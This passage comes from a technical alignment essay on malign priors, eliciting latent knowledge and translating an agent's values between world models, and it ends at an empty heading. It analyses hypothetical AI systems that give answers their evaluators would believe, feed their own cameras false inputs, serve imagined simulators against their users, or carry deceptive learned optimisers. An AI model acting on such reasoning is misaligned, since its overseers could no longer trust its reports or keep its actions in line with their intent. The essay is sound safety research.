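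A more promising idea was to train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, and to penalise only the change from each reporter to the next. An agent whose world model improves in small steps could choose its translation maps in the same way. A direct translator might need only a small amendment at each step, whereas switching to a human simulator would add many bits at once. The counterexample is a predictor that starts to represent the world in a second way. In the Game of Life, for example, it might begin to track *gliders* (patterns that move across the grid) as well as individual cells. The direct translator then needs a new set of rules, and adding a human simulator for the new part may take fewer bits.

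Several proposals involved training a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly conditions a language model on different levels of oversight during training, then aims for the answers of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. The Alignment Research Center objects that the simplest way to fit such data may be to model how people produced them. A model that did this would behave badly when asked about a level of oversight that could never have produced any data.

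*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct labels are not enough to guarantee honest answers. The theorem assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem of translating between models. Even then, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that gives whatever answers its evaluator would believe. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided it would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and an agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator.

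The first part of the theorem doesn't rule out a training method that prefers short descriptions, because such a method is not indifferent. But the preference helps only if the honest agent has the shorter description.

### The simplest account of a person's values

An agent could try to avoid translation by inferring what people value from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity fails here too. They divide a person's behaviour π into a reward function R, which says what the person values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) = π. They identify three degenerate pairs that always fit:

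- a planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the second pair's reward function.

All three degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair that fits. Running the shortest pair's planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three. On a reasonable reference machine, these instructions add only a small constant to the length.

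A similar argument shows that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If (p, R) fits the person's behavior, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as a penalty. The second pair describes someone who hates everything they seem to want and systematically fails to avoid it. The two pairs differ in length by at most the few bits needed to reverse the signs.

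Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones, but the theorem does not prove this. They support the conjecture with evidence that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include many such details. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person.

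More observations of behaviour would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the agent knows π completely. Information about values, which the two researchers call "normative assumptions", would help. Calibration data serve the same purpose for a translation map. A few reliable labels would rule out the reversed reward function, but not the human simulator, which reproduces those labels.

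### What simple reporters learn

Several experiments have tested whether simple reporters learn the truth or something else that agrees with it on the labelled cases. Many use *linear probes*, which classify a statement from a weighted sum of a language model's internal activity. Probes on the same layer have the same number of weights, so the experiments show which of several equally large reporters training favours. No experiment measured description length.

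Most of these experiments report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true case a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

Early results were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In an addition task, for instance, the models learned to accept sums in Bob's prompts if the first digit was one too high. They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer agree, and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than the training questions. Probes on the middle layers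 were the most reliable.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested probes on a model that had learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and to report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be tracking either one. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that gave every rival the false answer, probes trained this way on the final layer had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases. They ranked nearly every pair of rival cases with different secret bits backwards, as a probe for the answer the task calls for would.

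Probes trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000. They had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so the result shows only that the model's activity still contained the truth. The ally cases did little to determine how a probe would classify rival cases. Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under different system prompts. Both classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

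The false signal in that experiment was the answer the task called for, which is only an analogue of what a human would believe. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested something closer to human belief. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, with a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

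Canavan and colleagues also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, including a probe trained on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers. They suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most salient to the model. Salience can break ties between reporters in a similar way to short description length, though the two are not the same.

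A concept that isn't salient may be impossible to find without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and a method that uses no labels did no better than guessing. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that labels cause a different problem, because probes trained on human labels capture people's labelling choices rather than what the model itself represents as true.

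Adding labelled rival cases fixed Jayabahu's probes. Programmers could add such cases for any tampering they can stage, but not for tampering that no human understands.

### Comparison with simulated agents

The indirect map depends on fewer assumptions than a rival bridge built by simulated agents, which requires a universe that produces agents who want to influence someone else's decisions. The indirect map requires only observations that sometimes mislead and calibration data that don't cover those cases.

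The indirect map is also likely to be shorter than a rival bridge that runs W′. In the earlier illustrative figures, the rival takes 95 bits, 85 of which specify its channels and inhabitants who will interfere. The indirect map needs none of those 85 bits, because the two models already specify how histories produce observations. If it takes 30 bits, it has 2⁶⁵ times the rival's weight. An agent that used the shortest map would then feed its own cameras false inputs, even though the simulated agents had no influence on it.

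Removing the indirect map could give the rival's inhabitants that influence. Eight labelled hacks that left no trace in the observations would raise the indirect map's score to about 102 bits. The rival would stay at 95 because its inhabitants can repeat the labels. The labels would not narrow the gap between the rival and the intended map, which is at 1,000 bits.

Christiano's idea of specifying the map before O, O′ and P has the same limitation. The indirect map would be longer because it would have to describe all three itself, but simulated agents might be able to work them out. Conversely, a rule allowing only maps with no room for agents would exclude the rival but might still allow the indirect map. Christiano and colleagues similarly distinguish the problem of matching concepts from that of goal-directed programs arising during training, and doubt that researchers can safely work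 on one while assuming the other is solved.

Better sensors would help with the indirect map, which fails only where observations mislead, but they would do little against simulated agents, who can mistranslate anything. Correcting each translation soon after its use would expose both problems, but someone would have to know the right answer, and the indirect map fails exactly where a human observer would be fooled.

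## Can an agent protect its values by disregarding the possibility that it is simulated?

An agent could accept that it is probably in a simulation and still act as if it were not, because its decisions might shape the future of a whole universe if it is outside a simulation but affect only what the simulators allow if it is inside one. *Updateless decision theory*, which picks one policy for all the situations in which copies of an agent would follow it, supports this defence, but ordinary expected utility is enough to show how it works.

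Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure it is in a simulation. It can pursue its own goal or do what it thinks the simulators want. The scores below are invented and measure how well each choice serves the agent's goal.

| Situation | Probability | Pursue own goal | Obey the simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any simulation | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Inside a simulation | 99.9% | 0 | 10 |

The agent's expected score is 1,000 if it pursues its own goal and about 10 if it obeys the simulators. It therefore ignores them, although it will almost certainly gain nothing by doing so.

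The defence fails if the simulators' reward is worth more than about 1,001. In general, it works only if the stakes outside the simulation exceed the stakes inside by a larger factor than the odds in favour of being inside. With Kosoy's illustrative 100-bit lead, the stakes outside must be more than about 10³⁰ times as large. The defence doesn't protect an agent that only wants to stand at the right end of a corridor and doesn't care whether the corridor is simulated, because its stakes are the same in both situations.

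### The muman

Kosoy raised a more basic objection in reply to Christiano's 2016 post. The defence assumes that the agent knows its utility function, but an AI that is still working out what people value has no known function to rely on.

Suppose the AI infers a person's goals from their behaviour. A distant superintelligence, which Kosoy calls Mu, could try to take over this inference by simulating the AI together with a "muman", a being that looks human but has Mu's values. The AI can't tell from what it sees whether it is learning from a human or a muman.

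This changes the second row of the table, where the scores were low because the agent's own goal gave little weight to events inside the simulation. A muman's apparent values might give those events as much weight as a human's values give to events outside. If obeying Mu scores 1,000,000 in the second row, then obeying Mu has an expected score of 999,000, compared with 1,000 for serving the human. The agent also needs a way to compare a unit of human value with a unit of Mu's, and its observations don't provide one.

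Christiano agreed that updateless decision theory solves only some of the problems. He thought that something like the universal prior still plays a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function.

Translation maps have the same difficulty. An agent that has changed its world model scores new states with U∘φ, so it can't fill in the table until it has chosen the map φ. If it chooses the rival bridge, whose simulated inhabitants answer the translation questions, the first row will contain high scores for whatever those inhabitants want, and the agent can end up serving them even if it ignores every simulator.

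The rival bridge doesn't imply that the agent is in a simulation. The simulated universe is part of the program that computes the bridge, so an agent certain that it isn't simulated could still adopt that bridge. Acting as if it isn't simulated is more relevant when the agent's world model places it in a simulation. Even then, the agent needs a sound bridge to whichever model it acts on instead.

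### Which hypotheses should the agent ignore?

A commenter asked Kosoy why the AI couldn't discard simulation hypotheses before learning anyone's values. Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. An AI outside the simulation would be watching a real human, so it should recover human values if it never considered mumans.

The commenter accepted the reply that this filter is hard to specify. The agent's hypotheses are programs, and nothing in a program's text labels it as a simulation. A filter that rejected every universe containing computers would reject ours too.

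Kosoy later sketched a possible definition. Under each hypothesis, the AI would look for its *precursors*, meaning agents who could have prevented the AI from existing. Its programmers are precursors, and so are any simulators who could have declined to run it. The AI would discard any hypothesis in which one of its precursors was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

This test could miss some simulators. If a hypothesis explicitly includes the claim that the simulators create the AI, it contradicts the test's supposition that they don't, and the test gives no clear answer. Kosoy suggested also testing slightly less specific versions of each hypothesis. She had no concrete plan for the classifier that would distinguish humans from other precursors.

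Even if the test worked perfectly, it would not detect a rival bridge that runs its own universe, because the inhabitants of that universe did not help create the agent. Designers would need a separate test for agents inside bridges.

Another suggestion was to train the AI to dislike rebuilding its concepts because of arguments about its place among possible universes. If it had some other reason to consider such an argument, it would stop and ask for clarification. Kosoy thought something like this was conceivable but not trivial. It might keep an AI from reasoning its way into trusting simulators, but a search for the shortest map can select a rival bridge without considering any such argument.

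### Matolcsi's oracle

An agent may still need a filter even if it replaces the universal prior. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi 2024) derives the same kind of manipulation without using program length.

In Matolcsi's story, humans build a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. They must either fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. They ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of each choice ten years later. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice, because the humans would probably win and the demands are damaging and unjust.

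But the oracle notices that decisions this important are rare in base reality, the world outside all simulations. A short simulation containing only an oracle and its observations takes little compute, so there could be millions for every real case. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one, and that its simulators want to influence oracles like it. It also estimates that the neighbouring aliens' values are more common among possible simulators than human values. The simulators are therefore likely to show it a satisfied president if the humans give in, and an unhappy one if they fight. The oracle predicts that the president will approve of giving in, so the real humans give in and lose their territory.

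The simulators can live in a universe much like ours, as in Wei Dai's scenario, and gain their advantage by running many simulations. Matolcsi therefore thinks it doesn't matter whether very simple universes contain life or whether anyone can compute the universal prior. The oracle only needs reasonable guesses about who might be simulating it.

In Matolcsi's argument, the universal prior becomes relevant if the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many real and simulated oracles, and comparing their numbers requires some way of weighting them. The universal prior weights them by description length, so the simulators might need only one simulation, provided that it runs in a place with a very short description.

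In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi extends the conclusion to every formalised prior he can think of. He argues that simulations would outnumber real cases even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating minds at critical points in history. A rough calculation supports this for a civilisation with a single star. Eight billion human brains, at about 20 watts each, would use in a thousand years about 4 × 10⁻²² of the energy that the Sun gives off in a billion years. Matolcsi's two fractions multiply to 10⁻¹⁸, about 2,400 times as much. The comparison assumes that simulating a mind takes no more energy than running a brain.

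Matolcsi mainly blames the oracle's users for asking about probabilities when they cared about expected value. A correct decision about the aliens matters far more in base reality, where large parts of a universe depend on it. Similarly, he thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a simulation that will soon end with a message of thanks in the sky, but he would refuse a $100 bet on seeing the message, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation were about to end.

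He allows for exceptions, because a simulation could be very large or its owners could reward the agent in their own universe. If such an offer is valuable enough, he considers it a fair deal that should influence the agent's choice. In most cases, he still acts almost as if he were in base reality.

This is the defence from the start of the section, and it has the same limitation. Matolcsi assumes a decision-maker whose only goal is to do as much good as possible, and says his theory breaks down otherwise. Someone with that goal can compare the stakes inside and outside a simulation, but an agent that has not yet translated its goal into its new world model can't.

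### Is the oracle wrong to believe the simulators?

Matolcsi says the oracle makes no elementary mistake. Its users asked it to predict what it will observe, and if most oracles in its position are in simulations, its forecast is honest and may well be accurate for most of them. Wyeth once defended the universal prior in a similar way.

A commenter under Matolcsi's post replies that the oracle is defective because it works well only in simulations, whereas its users wanted predictions about the world they live in. Another suggests designing the oracle to optimize only for giving accurate answers to its makers in base reality. This would fix the error, but the designers would need the same filter as before to tell the oracle which of its possible makers are in base reality.

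The users may also have good reason to assign a different probability to being simulated. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet the aliens are taking over asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Both may be reasoning correctly from what they know. The farmer's experience is evidence against a simulation that contains only the oracle, but the oracle can't observe it.

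Giving the oracle the farmer's evidence would not solve the problem. The resources needed to simulate everyone on Earth could still be small compared with the future of a universe, so the oracle might conclude that the humans are in the simulation too.

The most doubtful step is the oracle's guess about what the simulators want. Some commenters argue that a simulation hypothesis is compatible with any set of values and so gives no reason to expect one instruction over another. Matolcsi answers that all simulators would welcome handing power to an AI that works out the distribution of their values and serves those values. He also expects a superintelligence to learn at least something about that distribution. The first reply is stronger because the oracle doesn't need to know which values are common, though it depends on the simulators preferring a share of the outcome to none and expecting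 the oracle to reason this way.

The oracle is therefore mistaken only if its task was to predict base reality. A translation map has a clearer standard, because it is mistaken if it doesn't match what the programmers meant. The number of simulated copies of the programmers doesn't affect this standard unless the agent is unsure which copies it should obey.

### Can a better decision theory help if the beliefs are manipulated?

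In the 2025 discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter argued that malign priors are mainly a problem of decision theory. On this view, simulators try to influence an agent only if they expect it to respond. They have no reason to simulate an agent that reliably refuses to respond, so such an agent can infer that it is probably outside their simulation.

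The commenter expressed this in probabilities. Let O be the agent's observations, q the real world, and q_M a world in which simulators M reproduce O to influence the agent. M is malign if

p(q | O) < p(q_M | O).

If the agent's decision procedure ignores M's simulation, M gains nothing by running it, so p(q_M | O) falls to zero and the real world becomes more probable. This supposition is a *logical counterfactual*, which means that it changes the result of the agent's own decision procedure and everything that depends on anyone's prediction of that result.

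Another commenter objected that the agent needs beliefs before it can do any of this. An agent applies a decision theory to a model of its situation, so if the prior has corrupted the model, a better decision theory will still be applied to the wrong model. A malign hypothesis also might not look like a threat from simulators. The agent might find only that its world model, whose workings it can't inspect, suddenly predicts a utility of −10¹⁰ for most of its actions. It couldn't refuse the simulators' demand because it wouldn't recognise it as one, and it couldn't ignore all its predictions because it needs them to choose actions.

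The first commenter could not say exactly which fact the counterfactual changes, and acknowledged that no one has formalised this kind of reasoning. The objection seems decisive for an agent whose world model is a black box. An agent that can see why its model predicts a disaster has a better chance of protecting its values, because it can disregard predictions that depend on someone rewarding or punishing its response. Even then, disregarding them deters only simulators that want to influence the agent, and others might simulate it out of curiosity.

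Deterrence could in principle also work against a rival bridge. If the bridge's inhabitants learned from the new world model that the agent rejects translations made by simulated agents, they would gain nothing by mistranslating. But the agent would first have to recognise such a bridge when its search produced one.

In a separate exchange, Wyeth argued that an agent using *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, does not trade with simulators in universes it doesn't believe it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief about its location. A commenter replied that such an agent can still be vulnerable if simulators run so many copies of it that it assigns a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation, and promise to reward obedience. If the reward is large enough, obeying is the rational choice even under causal decision theory.

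Wyeth pointed out that the agent learns something when a promised reward fails to arrive. Filan noted, however, that it may never discover that a threat was empty. The commenter replied that the agent might also discover a broken promise too late, after handing over all its power.

The commenter eventually agreed, for a different reason, that this was unlikely to happen to a real superintelligence. The commenter thought the first such systems would probably rely on rough common sense, as people do, and would adopt a formal decision theory only after studying problems like this one. This argument is less reassuring for an agent whose designers have already committed it to using the shortest map.

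## Do limits on computation or on the form of a bridge keep simulated agents out?

A rival bridge simulates a universe until agents appear in it, and description length does not count the computation this takes. Designers could add a penalty for computation, search only among bridges too simple to contain a universe, or require a bridge to preserve structure that the two world models share. Any such restriction must exclude the rival bridge and still allow the intended one.

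### Charging for running time

The simplest limit is a fixed cap on program length and number of steps. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* proposes giving equal weight to all programs that finish within these caps and ignoring the rest. This prior is computable and keeps a version of Solomonoff's bound, in which the predictor makes at most about K(P) bits' worth of extra mistakes compared with any program P that meets the limits.

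A *speed prior* allows slow programs but gives them less weight. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter trace the idea to Leonid Levin's work on programs that are both short and fast, and credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first prior based on it. A common version adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the time adds one bit. A steeper version adds the same number of bits for every step.

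Suppose a universe needs 10⁶⁰ steps to produce agents. A penalty logarithmic in the number of steps adds 199 bits, which might not change the outcome when the universe takes between 80 and 8,000 bits to describe. A penalty of one bit per million steps adds 10⁵⁴ bits, which no saving in length could offset.

### The true physics may be too slow

When the task is prediction, the intended hypothesis also has to simulate a universe. Another commenter in the same discussion objects that a time limit will usually rule out our own universe, because its physics takes so much computation. The fastest known methods for simulating quantum systems exactly on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the system's size.

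The predictor would then have to rely on programs that don't describe the real laws. The commenter expects a search through so many programs to find another efficient learning algorithm, possibly with goals of its own. The proposer of the cap accepted the use of approximations, since most of science outside particle physics also consists of them. For safety, the proposer relied on the error bound. But a program with goals can stay within that bound and still make its false predictions when they matter.

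### Agents who invent a faster method

Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) prompted the most detailed debate about speed priors, partly because he offered cash prizes for objections. The post describes an AI that works for an operator in a sealed room. Each session in the room is an *episode*, and the AI tries to maximise only its reward during that episode. The first version multiplied each world model's weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of computation steps the model needed per episode and β is a constant below 1.

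Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for pointing out that slow physics could help simulated agents. If the real laws take too long to run, the leading hypothesis might be an alien superintelligence that lives in a faster universe and invents quick ways to predict the operator. Christiano expressed the advantage in bits. Suppose that the laws of physics take n bits to describe and a good fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. A speed prior working as intended has to specify all N bits. The aliens need only find the n-bit laws, and can then derive the approximation by reasoning. For illustration, if n is 1,000 and N is 100,000, the prior would still favor the aliens as long as their own universe and its running time added less than 99,000 bits.

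Cohen replied that running a fast method directly is always quicker than running agents who choose that method and also watch for a chance to deviate. Dai agreed, but said the method could take far more bits to specify directly than the agents would. Cohen then suggested that a short program could do science without a motive, and that adding a later betrayal would only lengthen it. Christiano asked for an example. A brute-force search for good approximations has a short description but is much too slow to keep any weight under a speed prior, and he suspected that an agent could match any faster search. Cohen had no complete example but noted that many powerful algorithms are short.

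They also disagreed about how much computing inside a simulated world would slow the agents down. Cohen was 97% confident that it would slow them by at least a factor of two, and 75% confident that the slowdown would be extreme. Christiano answered that one bug in the program for the agents' physics could let them write code directly for the reference machine and run it at full speed. Dai pointed out that this depends on the machine, since some languages have no command that runs text as native code. Python's exec, which made the detour through Python worthwhile in Xu's example, is such a command. Designers could choose a machine without one, and Christiano thought that would be fine if it improved safety. Dai warned that the program describing the agents' universe could still include the few routines they use most, which would recover most of the lost speed.

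Christiano's other main objection, worth $90, was that Cohen's prior penalized the steps a world model took to make predictions but not the steps taken to write that model. A program could therefore compute the predictions for the first million episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions, and write them into the model as a table. This adds only a few bits to the program, and looking up a prediction takes few steps. If β is 0.999 and the physics needs at least 10¹⁵ steps per episode, the honest model starts about 1.4 trillion bits behind. It would catch up only after more episodes than the largest number that any program of about a trillion bits can print. Cohen conceded the point and later replaced the prior.

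Bridges have the same loophole. The inhabitants of a rival bridge can write out the whole map as a list, which the agent can then consult almost instantly. To close the loophole, a penalty on running time has to count the time spent producing the map as well as using it.

### Charging for memory

The design published in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) penalizes memory use instead. A world model can use only ℓ tape cells during an episode, and its weight is proportional to β^ℓ, which shrinks as ℓ grows. Between episodes, its tape is unlimited. A model that tracks only the sealed room should need less tape than one that also tracks how the AI's actions change the outside world and how those changes affect its reward.

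The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate unwanted model needs more memory than the true model. Under that assumption, the chance that the AI will keep using such models forever approaches zero as β approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues found some support for the assumption in a public ranking of game-playing programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments.

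This protects a translation map much less than it protects Cohen's AI. The theorem concerns models that give the AI a reason to influence the outside world, and its guarantee holds only after an unknown number of episodes, while calibration data are finite. A universe of simulated agents could also run on the unrestricted tape between episodes and leave a compact predictor on the short tape. To prevent this, designers of a bridge would have to limit the memory used at every stage.

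### A map has less to compute than physics

Time limits suit translation better than prediction, because the world model has already computed the physics. A map only has to read a finished state of W′. To find diamond, it can count the protons in each nucleus and check the neighbouring nuclei, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of nuclei. The rival bridge has to simulate a universe until agents evolve, and then keep simulating it while they think.

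The table compares the two charges, assuming that the intended map takes a million steps on a small state.

| Bridge | Steps | Logarithmic charge | One bit per million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended map | 10⁶ | 20 bits | 1 bit |
| Rival bridge | 10⁶⁰ | 199 bits | 10⁵⁴ bits |

In the earlier illustration, the shortest rival was 165 bits long, which gave it an 835-bit lead over a 1,000-bit map. The logarithmic penalty reduces that lead to about 656 bits. The steep penalty eliminates the lead, whether or not the physics in W′ is slow.

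A steep penalty on computation works less well when the intended map requires a lot of computation. Checking whether a diamond is inside a vault takes one comparison of positions, but deciding whether a person has given informed consent may require a model of that person's mind. A penalty mild enough to allow that map may also allow an agent. The agent need not have evolved. Dai expected that a moderately steep penalty would most favor an AI written directly as a program, with no universe around it.

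Speed also affects the indirect map. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) lists speed among several additions to a simplicity prior that help a direct translator more than an imitation of a human, but it identifies none that works without the simplicity term. If the direct translator can be arbitrarily more complex than the imitation, the simplicity term can outweigh the speed term.

### The smallest circuit

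Designers could go further and penalize only computation. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so it needs a separate gate for every operation. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent that solves it for reasons of its own. He suspected not, because if part of the circuit works out whether to answer correctly and always concludes "yes", replacing that part with "yes" would make the circuit smaller. This is hard to prove because the agent's reasoning could be scrambled throughout the circuit, as if encrypted, so that no efficient procedure could locate the part to remove.

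The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave a conditional argument for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He considers tasks of the form "classify this image, given these training examples". Suppose the smallest circuit for a large collection of such tasks is a learning algorithm, which searches for a good policy and then runs it. Suppose also that on one task the search finds a deceptive policy. Hubinger combines the collection into a single task. The smallest circuit for that task is the same learning algorithm, so it behaves deceptively on some input.

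Although the circuit is small, it doesn't search for small circuits. It may instead prefer policies with short descriptions, which would bring back the weakness that the penalty on computation was meant to remove. Hubinger calls the missing step "forwarding the guarantee".

A commenter doubted the first supposition, because a circuit that already contained the right policies, or good rules of thumb for each task, would be smaller than one that had to learn them. Hubinger answered that stored answers take more space as tasks are added, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception or of search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit misbehaves. It does not show whether such a set exists.

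A circuit can bridge two fixed world models with one set of rules, so it has little need to learn. But a universal translator, which takes any pair of models and some calibration data and returns a map, faces exactly the kind of learning task Hubinger describes. An agent that expects to replace its world model many times would need something like this translator unless it searched for a new small circuit after each change, which would be safer.

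Later work hasn't settled the question. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned combination of speed and simplicity penalties can largely prevent malign priors, though an AI might still become deceptive because of goals it acquired early in training. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* proposes several ways to work toward the guarantee and describes another that failed.

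### Which maps have room for agents?

De Blanc's translation maps are tables of probabilities. The table for the corridor has four rows and five columns. It doesn't compute anything, so it can't contain a universe. But designers still have to choose the entries. If they rank tables by K, the length of the shortest program that prints each one, that program may simulate a universe whose inhabitants fill in the table. De Blanc's own criterion avoids this because it doesn't depend on the length of a table's description.

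Designers could instead measure the length of the table as written. With four old states, each entry of a deterministic map takes two bits, so every map for ten uncalibrated states takes 20 bits. The roughly one million possible maps are then equally long, and description length doesn't break the tie between them, which was its purpose. Breaking the tie requires a language in which regular maps have shorter descriptions than irregular ones.

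Such a language is safe if a short description can't start a long computation. If naming the inputs of a gate takes 12 bits, a 1,000-bit description of a circuit can specify 83 gates, which perform 83 operations. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of internal states, can loop indefinitely. But if the description has to spell out what each state does, 1,000 bits are enough for about 75 states, or 6 bits of memory. A general program of 1,000 bits can run the Game of Life on an unlimited grid forever. Of the three, only the general program is unsafe, because it combines unlimited time with unlimited memory in a description of fixed length.

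Large neural networks are unsafe for a different reason. Each run of a network has far too few operations for a civilisation to evolve, but it can have enough for an agent. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) analyses networks that training has turned into optimisers, which search for ways to achieve an objective. A map in the form of such a network could mistranslate on purpose without simulating any universe.

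How much such a limit helps depends on the goal. A small circuit can easily identify "a nucleus with six protons" if W′ already describes nuclei. Finding people among quantum fields and assessing their wellbeing may require a class of maps large enough to include simulated agents too. The rival bridge had its largest advantage for goals of this second kind.

### Maps that respect changes

Christiano considered testing how a map responds to small changes instead of limiting its size. In the cat example, the indirect map translates both a real cat and a hacked camera as a real cat. States close to the real cat contain a cat in a slightly different place, while some states close to the hacked camera contain a botched hack that anyone could spot on the video. The indirect map therefore jumps from "real cat" to "hacked camera" between neighbouring states, which the intended map doesn't do.

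Christiano made this more precise with a set of changes described in ordinary language, such as "suppose the camera turned a little to the left". Let f′(t, s′) be the result of making change t to a state s′ of the new model, and f(t, s) the result of making it to a state s of the old one. A good map c should satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Changing the world and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then changing. If a hack makes an empty room appear to contain a cat from only one angle, the indirect map fails this test. Turning the camera and then translating gives "empty room", while translating first and then turning the camera gives "room with a cat, seen from further left". The map would pass if the hack worked from every angle.

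Christiano could not turn the condition into a usable method, because someone first has to specify f′. The new model's states aren't labelled to show which alteration counts as turning a camera. The easiest way to learn this is to use the indirect map to carry the meaning over from the human's model, but then the test assumes what it was meant to check. Treating states as neighbours when their descriptions differ by a few bits avoids this circularity, but he thought such assumptions very brittle.

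The corridor shows two further difficulties. The known changes there are a step left and a step right, and a step into a wall leaves the agent in place. With five squares and two steps, a map from the five-square corridor to the four-square one must satisfy ten equations. No map satisfies them all, so the condition has to allow some error. The left map and the right map each violate two equations, so they remain tied.

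Symmetry in the old model can let several maps pass the test, even when the equations hold exactly. Suppose that g rearranges the old model's states and commutes with every change, so that g(f(t, s)) = f(t, g(s)). If c passes the test, the map that applies c and then g passes too. Simulated agents who know both models could pick whichever passing map suits them. The condition therefore protects the agent's values only to the extent that all the passing maps translate them the same way.

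### Concepts that both models must contain

For some concepts, structure can fully determine the translation between world models. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider two agents who assign the same probabilities to all observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when a variable in one model must be a function of a variable in the other.

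Suppose someone cuts a crystal in half and measures the halves separately, with results X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be a variable in the old model, such as the kind of crystal, and Λ′ a variable in the new model, such as the arrangement of its nuclei. Two conditions guarantee that Λ is a function of Λ′:

- *Mediation*: Λ′ accounts for everything the two results have in common. Anyone who knows Λ′ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
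- *Redundancy*: either result alone is enough to determine Λ.

By redundancy, Λ is something the two results have in common, and by mediation, Λ′ already contains everything of that sort. One inequality expresses the argument and also covers cases where the conditions hold only approximately:

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂).

H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ in bits, and I is the information the two results still share. If both conditions hold exactly, the right-hand side is zero and Λ′ determines Λ. A variable that satisfies both conditions within its own model is a *natural latent*.

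Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation without further assumptions. Redundancy is necessary because a new model could use X₁ itself as its hidden variable. X₁ counts as a mediator because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If Λ has to be a function of every mediator, it has to be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

If a concept meets these conditions, the shared probabilities determine its translation, so the agent doesn't need to choose the shortest map and simulated agents can't influence the result. This is the most promising of the structural restrictions, but it covers less than it seems to, because an agent usually adopts a new model that predicts better than the old one, and the two models therefore agree about only some observations.

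The guarantee also limits only the average error. In the cat example, the video leaves an average of only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether there is a cat, so redundancy very nearly holds. Yet a map that translates every hacked camera as a real cat has an error of that size. This error stays within the theorem's bound because hacks are rare, but an agent that gains from hacks can make them common.

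### The reference machine as a target

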